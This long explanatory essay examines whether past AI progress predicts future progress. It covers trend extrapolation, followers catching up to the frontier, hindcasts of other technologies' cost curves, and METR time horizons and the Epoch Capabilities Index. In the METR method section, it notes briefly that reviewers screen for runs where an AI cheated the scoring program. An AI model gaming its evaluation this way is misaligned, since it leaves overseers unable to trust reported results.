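# Does the past pace of AI progress predict its future, and how much of it is followers catching up?

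## What does it mean to forecast AI from its past rate of progress?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, such as writing software without supervision or doing most of the office work people are now paid to do. Such an event has no close precedent, so most forecasters start with the record of how fast AI has improved so far. They fit a curve to past measurements and extend it to later dates, a method called trend extrapolation.

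Extrapolating from past progress produces a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, best given as a probability distribution. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post from earlier in 2026, gives a typical timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. It puts the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. The 50 percent date, 2034, is the median of that distribution. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the median from the mode, the single most likely year. The mode is usually earlier than the median, because a capability can arrive decades later than expected but can't arrive before the present.

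A forecast date also means little without a stated milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

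To extrapolate AI progress, researchers first have to measure it, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which they score one AI system after another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that systems soon ace the test, somebody writes a harder one, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, while human experts score around 90, according to Sarma and colleagues. After that, the leading models all scored in the high 80s, and the exam could hardly distinguish them. A single benchmark therefore tracks progress for only a few years. Researchers have since found ways to combine many tests into one scale, or to grade tasks by how long they take a person, as the nonprofit evaluator METR does.

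Training compute has no such ceiling. It is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Sarma and colleagues, training compute for the leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that it doubles about every six months for machine-learning models in general, which is about fourfold a year.

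### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time grows exponentially, and the time it takes to double is its doubling time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on slowing AI by agreement, writes the growth of the world's installed computing capacity like this:

$$K(t) = K_0 e^{gt}, \qquad g = \frac{\ln 2}{6}$$

Here $t$ counts months and $K_0$ is the capacity at the start. With this value of $g$, capacity doubles every six months, so one unit becomes 2 after half a year, 4 after a year, 16 after two years and 1,024 after five. On an ordinary graph, the early years look almost flat and the last year looks like a sudden surge, even though the growth rate is the same throughout.

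A logarithmic scale makes that visible because it gives equal height to equal multiplication, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $\ln K = \ln K_0 + gt$, a straight line with slope $g$ that anyone can extend with a ruler.

Extrapolating from a constant doubling time is convenient, but it makes dates look more certain than they are. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and is estimated to double every six months, but actually doubles every five. It then reaches 1,024 after 50 months instead of 60, and 4,096 by month 60. A few noisy measurements may not be enough to distinguish the two rates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) warns that small differences in how fast things speed up can lead to very large differences in when they happen.

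### Where the past rate gets in

The most direct method is to extend the trend in capability itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one statistical scale and finds that the best of them improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continues, the best models will score around 4.4 in October 2028, after three years of progress equal to three more gaps of that size. The paper acknowledges that this method doesn't model what drives progress, so it can't predict a slowdown if those drivers weaken or a speedup if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The same method applied in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress.

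Other forecasters start with the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power. The simplest version of this method needs a target and a growth rate. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, assumed that computing power would keep growing at its usual pace, and predicted human-level AI in 2029 (Erdil, 2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*).

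Newer forecasting models multiply several rates together. *Agreements Have a Clock* models the pace of capability progress as research productivity times research capacity, and capacity grows with the square root of research compute. Quadrupling compute thus doubles the pace, and if compute doubles every six months, capacity doubles every twelve. Productivity rises tenfold between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. With the paper's chosen settings, a developer going at full speed gets from the first to the second in 18 months, but this estimate depends on the accuracy of the rates used.

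Some of those rates are very uncertain. Better training methods let developers reach the same result with less compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at about threefold a year but notes that studies cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, a twofold annual gain compounds to 16-fold and a sixfold gain to almost 1,300-fold. A forecast that multiplies this gain by growth in compute is therefore very uncertain, however precise the compute figures are.

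A forecast can also rely on a past rate without using a graph, through someone's impression of how fast the field has progressed. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in the previous 20 years. An expert who answered "a tenth" would have implied another 180 years at the same speed. Erdil writes that Hanson extrapolated from the answers and got a century or longer. Large expert surveys mostly ask for dates directly, but the respondents lived through the same 20 years, and their dates may also reflect their sense of that progress.

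Erdil thinks forecasters should rely much less on the past rate of progress. Erdil argues that extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do with some minimal competence, but fails for tasks it cannot yet do at all. As evidence, Erdil cites a table of what AI could do in 2016, published that year by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table does not include question answering, programming, image generation or mathematics, so forecasters had no past progress on these tasks to extrapolate.

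Erdil instead reasons from the difficulty of the task, with the human brain as proof that a solution exists. Evolution can have used at most about 10<sup>45</sup> operations to find the brain's learning algorithm, and AI developers have used perhaps 10<sup>30</sup> so far, at the high end. The amount needed might therefore lie anywhere in the remaining fifteen powers of ten. If computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of them, which gives about a 20 percent chance of reaching that amount by then. Erdil halves this for model error, then argues that the real chance is significantly higher than the resulting 10 percent. This is a clever way to avoid extrapolating from past AI progress, but the thousandfold figure is hard to derive without extrapolating from past growth in computing.

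### Will it last, and whose rate was it?

All of these methods raise the question of whether the rate of progress will persist. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development drew up four scenarios for AI in 2030, and Bengio and colleagues pair each with a historical precedent. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after its golden era. Chips kept doubling in computing power about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. A forecaster who assumed a constant growth rate would have been right about chips, far too optimistic about aircraft and too cautious about DNA sequencing. The experts who developed the scenarios consider all four plausible for AI.

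People ask much less often whose rate of progress it was. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI system has reached by a given date. A follower is a developer, firm or country trying to reach a level that another has already reached. A follower knows that the level can be reached and often knows roughly how, whereas a pioneer has to find out whether it can be reached, and usually tries many approaches that fail. The follower effect is the part of a follower's speed that comes from the pioneer having gone first.

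A follower's lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. Suppose a company's lag falls from twelve months to six over a year. In that year it has made eighteen months' worth of frontier progress, so it is moving 1.5 times as fast as the frontier did. Extrapolating from this trend gives a forecast that the company will catch up after another year and then pull ahead at the same speed. The forecast may be sound up to the point where the company catches up, but beyond that it assumes the company will be just as quick with nobody left to follow, and the company's record contains no evidence about that.

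Developers act as if the effect were real. In November 2026 METR published an outside review of the pace of research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with a good deal redacted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions, commercial sensitivity and the risk of "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Companies have other motives for secrecy, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

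The two doubts are easily confused, which leads to mistakes. A trend fitted to many fast followers can flatten when they catch up with the leaders, even if the frontier has not slowed. It can also steepen because more firms have started catching up, which can look like acceleration. Plotting only the record-setting models helps, but the lead changes hands, and a company that takes it may have made most of its progress by following others.

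### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now does a considerable part of the work of improving AI. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Most of the speed-up came from AI itself, with human researchers still in control, and faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This compares one company with its own past, so both doubts apply to it. Forecasters have still moved their dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster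 among them with the shortest timeline had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent. Thezvi puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues reported central estimates for AGI in the 2030s from prediction markets and compute models. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected progress to be slower than it was. Forecasts dated before November 2026 are best read as a record of what people believed at the time.

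### Why the dates matter to policy

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. How bad the dilemma is depends on how much time there is, and Sarma and colleagues sort policies accordingly. Technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems are worth having on any timeline. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if time is short, but they have drawbacks that are hard to see, such as research that is never pursued. Governments can wait for signs of displacement before helping displaced workers, but setting up the programs takes years of legislative and administrative work.

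That last point is hard to reconcile with the same study's remark that the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 has little operational consequence. If a programme takes three years to set up, the three years between those dates are enough to set it up. Lifland and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their new dates and call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development, followed by an international agreement. Thezvi adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it collapses when the crucial events come later.

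It also matters whether the past rate of progress was the pioneers' or the followers'. If followers progress quickly mainly because of the pioneers' work, a pause at the frontier also slows them as they approach it, and a lead offers little protection because they close it quickly. If they depend little on that work, a developer that pauses alone should expect rivals to catch up and overtake it.

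## How well have past trends predicted other technologies?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI for 2027 or 2034, but other technologies have decades of records that researchers can use to test extrapolation. In a method called hindcasting, they pick a past year, fit a trend only to data from before that year, and compare the resulting forecast with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas this way on the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar power, aluminium and beer. The data covered 10 to 39 years for each technology.

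Moore's law originally described the growing number of transistors on a chip. In the general form that Nagy and colleagues tested, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, proposed in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The choice among the remaining formulas mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

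The near-tie arises because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total production $Q$ grows as $e^{gt}$ and cost falls as $Q^{-w}$, which is Wright's law, then cost falls as $e^{-wgt}$, which is Moore's law. The data could therefore hardly show whether costs fall because time passes or because people put in more effort. A war can help to separate these explanations, because it raises production for reasons unrelated to cost. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of the Second World War in which extra demand did push prices down, as Wright's law implies, but a plain exponential trend predicted about equally well. Forecasting with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. When Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) tested the law on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*,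 they assumed that future production was known, which it never is in a real forecast.

Under every formula, forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they went. Using solar data from 1977 to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

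### How forecast error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the drift (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and $n_t$ is the shock, whose typical size is $K$. Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of materials makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's cost starts from the higher level. An ordinary regression line instead assumes that cost returns to the line after every deviation. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short horizons.

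To make a forecast, they take the average yearly change over the last $m$ years and extend it from the latest cost for $\tau$ more years. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and since they are independent, their variances add up to $K^2\tau$. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because past shocks affected it. Its variance is $K^2/m$, and the mistake repeats in each of the $\tau$ years, so it contributes $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together they give

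$$\text{expected squared error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The table shows this calculation for records of 7 and 30 years. The last two columns use the volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured for solar modules ($K = 0.15$) and for DRAM, a type of computer memory ($K = 0.38$). A typical miss of 2 means the actual cost is twice or half the forecast.

| Record, $m$ | Years ahead, $\tau$ | $\tau + \tau^2/m$ | Share due to the wrong drift | Typical miss, solar | Typical miss, DRAM |
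|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4.3 | 30% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 10 | 24.3 | 59% | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 3 | 3.3 | 9% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 13.3 | 25% | 1.7 | 4.0 |

A long record hardly reduces the squared error of a three-year forecast, but it nearly halves that of a ten-year forecast. When the forecast period is longer than the record, most of the expected error comes from misestimating the rate. Forecasters also have to estimate $K$ from the same record, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$. This factor is 1.5 for the short record and only 1.07 for the long one.

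Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts, each based on five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. They attribute this to shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next. The model matches the data well with a carry-over parameter of 0.63, but they chose that value to make it match. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only 0.25, so the explanation is less well established than the doubling itself.

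The choice of technologies probably also makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which technologies to drop. Even among the 53, progress over horizons beyond about 11 years tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this.

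Expert judgement has not obviously done better than extrapolating past trends. According to Farmer and Lafond, for several decades forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

### Trends that lasted and trends that stopped

Solar power is the best-known case of a trend that continued after forecasters expected it to end. In the International Energy Agency's 2018 baseline scenario, yearly installations declined to 90 gigawatts by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). The world installed 605 gigawatts in 2025, almost seven times that amount (pv magazine, *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025*, 2026). The agency still expects installations to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). This forecast may prove more accurate than earlier ones, since installations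 grew by only 12 percent in 2025, a rate that doubles them in about six years.

Moore's law lasted even longer. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year over 38 years. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* notes that progress in computer hardware stayed smooth across major changes in the underlying technology. Someone who knew the limits of one way of making chips could therefore still have been wrong about how far chips would improve.

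New generations of aircraft engine also kept the airspeed record climbing at first. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how each generation improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. The past records alone were not enough to predict this, but an engineer could have worked out the last engine's limit, and an economist could have predicted that no country would fund the next one.

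A forecaster who expects a trend to flatten can fit an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, grows fastest at its inflection point, and then levels off. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, shows that the usual methods put the ceiling too low when the curve is fitted too early, even when the data cover 30 percent of it. *Sigmoids behaving badly* explains that early fits do poorly because data from the growth phase contain little information about what will eventually slow the growth.

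Data from mature technologies can help forecast the adoption of newer ones. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their adoption curves have much the same shape. Using that shape, they typically forecast adoption to within a factor of two, even when a technology had reached only 5 percent of its eventual level. However, every technology in the sample grew to maturity, and a new one may not. The forecasts can also be wide, with a 90 percent range for solar output in 2050 of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

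Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law as a default for trends that nobody understands, which means expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. The chance that a trend of age $a$ ends within the next $s$ years is then $s/(a+s)$. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it is seven years old and has a 22 percent chance of ending within two years. Counting instead from 2010, since when training compute has grown quickly, gives 11 percent. Lindy's law can also be badly wrong in a single case. Passenger aircraft had been getting faster for 30 years by 1960, so the law would have given even odds that they would keep getting faster until 1990, but their speed levelled off almost immediately.

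### Sudden jumps

Progress can also rise suddenly above its trend. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used about 1.74 million product records to track the best electronic components on sale each year. It examined 29 capabilities closely, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted any rise of more than about 26 percent between observations as a substantial advance. Seventy-eight percent of these advances were complete within a year. Steady growth over a decade can thus consist of a few large steps with little progress between them, and a forecast may get the average rate right but be years off on when a particular level is reached. When M'Hamdi and Jeong extended the study to 204 capabilities, giving their model extra information about the products and manufacturers in each market did not improve its forecasts.

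Much larger jumps are rarer. The research group AI Impacts looked for them to get a baseline for how likely AI is to make one (*Discontinuous progress investigation*). It measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In 38 trends, Grace (2020) counts ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than a century (*Discontinuous progress in history*). Before 1945, for example, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

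Some sudden jumps on one measure came from steady progress on another. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903 but could not cross the Atlantic until 1919. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the speed record for Atlantic crossings jumped, even though aircraft speed had been improving for years. Grace thinks someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted a similar jump when intercontinental missiles arrived.

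In any given year, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, clear jump, but these jumps accounted for around 14 percent of all progress. They often came with a lasting change of pace. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

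About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump, but critics dispute what that figure means. AI Impacts investigated technologies that people had suggested because they seemed discontinuous, so Grace treats the share as an upper bound at best. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them (24 percent) had made a big jump, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. This sample is fairer, but the judgements are one person's, based mostly on reading Wikipedia. A commenter who worked on the AI Impacts study replied that some entries, such as robotics, are so broad that they would probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps were very rare.

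The size of a jump also depends on the measure and the curve. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram but not clearly an improvement per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that bends upwards, which fits the earlier data better. One critic, commenting on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues that a smooth measure can always be found in hindsight, so the claim that progress is continuous explains nothing. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, similarly see prominent disputes about AI's future as philosophical disagreements about the history of technology. The critic's objection is much weaker when a forecaster names the measure and the curve in advance, as hindcasting requires.

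### What carries over to AI

Farmer and Lafond's formula can give a rough idea of how far off to expect an AI forecast to be. They found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, which matters for AI because its trends are among the fastest. Suppose a measure of AI capability behaves like the price of transistors or DRAM, and we have seven years of data. After doubling the squared error, as their tests suggest, a three-year forecast typically misses by about 1.4 years of progress if AI is like transistors and 2.5 if it is like DRAM. A ten-year forecast typically misses by about 3.3 and 5.9 years, respectively. So if a trend line drawn in late 2026 reaches some level in 2029, AI could easily reach that level two years earlier or later, even if the underlying trend doesn't change.

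In a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, so using frequent model releases to test AI every month instead of every year improves the estimate of the noise but not of the rate. A better estimate of the rate requires a longer record. A regression through dozens of models will often have much narrower error bars, because it assumes that deviations from the line are temporary.

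Finding a consistent measure is a bigger problem. A kilowatt-hour is the same in every decade, but an AI benchmark soon becomes too easy, often within two years of its release according to Sarma and colleagues. Farmer and Lafond's correction for short records applies only when there are more than three yearly changes. Forecasters therefore have to join several tests into one long series, and any error in joining them adds to the errors in the table.

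Training compute has a fixed unit and a longer record, so it is much more like the series in these studies. Sarma and colleagues also consider it one of the more trustworthy inputs to a forecast, because it follows from the economics of hardware. But compute and capability have grown together, which again makes it hard to tell Moore's law from Wright's. If developers start increasing compute more slowly, a forecast based on time will still predict the old pace of progress, while one based on inputs will predict a slowdown. The years in which compute and capability both grew steadily are poor evidence about which forecast is right.

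The historical rate of jumps is also less reassuring than it looks, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress and AI's inputs grow fast. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret American project that spends $1 trillion on AI when the largest projects cost about $100 million. Computing for AI was then growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold leap would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little to count as even a small discontinuity.

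## How is AI progress measured, and what do the trend lines say?

Forecasters mostly rely on two measures of AI progress that outlast any single benchmark. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number. The time horizon is better known and has influenced forecasts more. Even Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project's view that the time horizon is "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

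### How METR arrives at a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in March 2025 with about 170 tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 in January 2026. Most tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result.

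METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that METR had no valid human times for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

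The AI then gets the same instructions, along with software tools, and tries every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. METR now has a long list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time, and fits a logistic curve to it:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $p$ is the AI's chance of success and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. A more capable AI has a higher $\alpha$, while $\beta$ sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50 percent chance of success, the odds are 1 and the left side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80 percent, the odds are 4 and the horizon is shorter, at $t = 2^{(\alpha - \ln 4)/\beta}$.

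The last AI on METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026. Its 50 percent horizon is at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives its 80 percent horizon as 4 hours. If the horizons are exactly 16 and 4 hours, $\beta$ is about 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are four to one on a 4-hour task, two to one at 8 hours, even at 16 hours and one to two at 32 hours.

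A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 16 hours, and the AI usually finishes them much sooner. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and an AI often gets the same result each time it tries a given task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern throughout the data. Every run ended the same way in 83 percent of AI-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if runs were independent. Trying again after a failure therefore helps much less than a 50 percent success rate suggests.

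### One scale from many benchmarks

The ECI needs no human times. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, resembles item-response theory, a family of statistical techniques for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each AI model $m$ gets one capability number, $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$, which is low if its questions range widely from easy to hard. The predicted score is

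$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The paper puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 2, GPT-5 should therefore score 50 percent and GPT-4 about 11 percent.

The researchers used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that jointly best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark are still placed on one scale, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both using an old benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch AI rescales the numbers again for its published index.

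Neither this calculation nor METR's uses release dates, so the steady rise over time is a finding rather than something the researchers built in. But the ECI describes a model's capability with one number, which is only roughly accurate. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The newest benchmarks also probably look harder than they are, since few models have done well on them yet.

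An ECI point has no obvious meaning, so researchers often translate the index into hours. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each additional unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long. The frontier gains 0.55 of these units a year, which implies that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year on the published index since late 2024. OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025 from an internal version, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. The two calculations agree closely, but both conversion rates come from METR's horizons, so they are not independent evidence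 that METR is right.

### From 16 hours to a working year

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, this long-run figure stayed the same, but the horizon had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. METR later put the doubling time for 2024 to 2026 at about 105 days. Whether the pace changed depends partly on the curve fitted to the data, although Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

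A person works about 167 hours a month and 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes $\log_2(2000/16)$ doublings, or almost exactly seven. The table shows how long frontier models would take to get there at each rate, counting from spring 2026.

| Models behind the rate | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
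| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2024–2026 | 105 days | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Since 2024, January 2026 estimate | 89 days | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

Frontier models would reach a time horizon of one working year in about 2030 at the first rate and in 2028 at the third. The original paper's extrapolation reached a one-month horizon in 2030. Recent models are well above that paper's trend line, so even at the old, slow rate, growth from a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 would reach one month in 2028.

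An error in the starting point shifts the forecast dates less than an error in the rate. If the true horizon of Mythos Preview was 32 hours instead of 16, every date in the table would be one doubling earlier, which is between three and seven months. Any mistake that changes all the task times by the same proportion also shifts every date by a fixed amount. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, listed several such mistakes for METR (2026) in January. For example, using an ordinary average of the human times would make the tasks about 25 percent longer, and the fastest engineers at AI companies would finish them sooner than METR's contractors did. A 25 percent change is a third of a doubling, or about five weeks at the 105-day rate.

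Mistakes that grow with the length of the task are more serious, because they bend the trend line. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are too high, recent models look more capable than they are and the calculated doubling time is too short. Kwa credits this concern to a colleague, Tom Cunningham, but argues that the long-run rate is still reliable, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, far more than any plausible timing error.

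The January revision showed how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The models had not changed, but lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models made the trend line steeper, raising METR's estimate of the rate of progress since 2023 by about a fifth.

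It is also hard to say what a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, would mean. Every task in METR's set is self-contained, whereas most projects that take a person months involve colleagues, and a year-long project normally includes a year of feedback from a manager. Kwa points out that METR has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so nobody can say whether an AI with a horizon of years would need it. An AI with a 50 percent horizon of 2,000 hours would also still fail half the tasks of that length. If the 80 percent horizon remains a quarter of the 50 percent one, it will reach 2,000 hours two doublings later, which is seven months at the faster rate and fourteen at the slower.

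### Do longer tasks get steadily harder?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks and 26 AIs by replacing the formula's straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the data. In their fuller model, a task can also be harder or easier than its length would predict, and related tasks can be unusually hard or easy together.

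The curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

To check that their models weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. On average, their predictions were more accurate than a METR-style model's on all twelve measures they used. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are almost the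 same, so the finding barely changes the 16-hour starting point.

It doesn't overturn the trend either, as Nguyen and Fithian say. Their models also give every AI a single ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's line thus seems to be a good record of ability at software tasks in general. It is less accurate as a literal record of task length, since a more accurate line would rise sharply through the flat stretch instead of climbing steadily.

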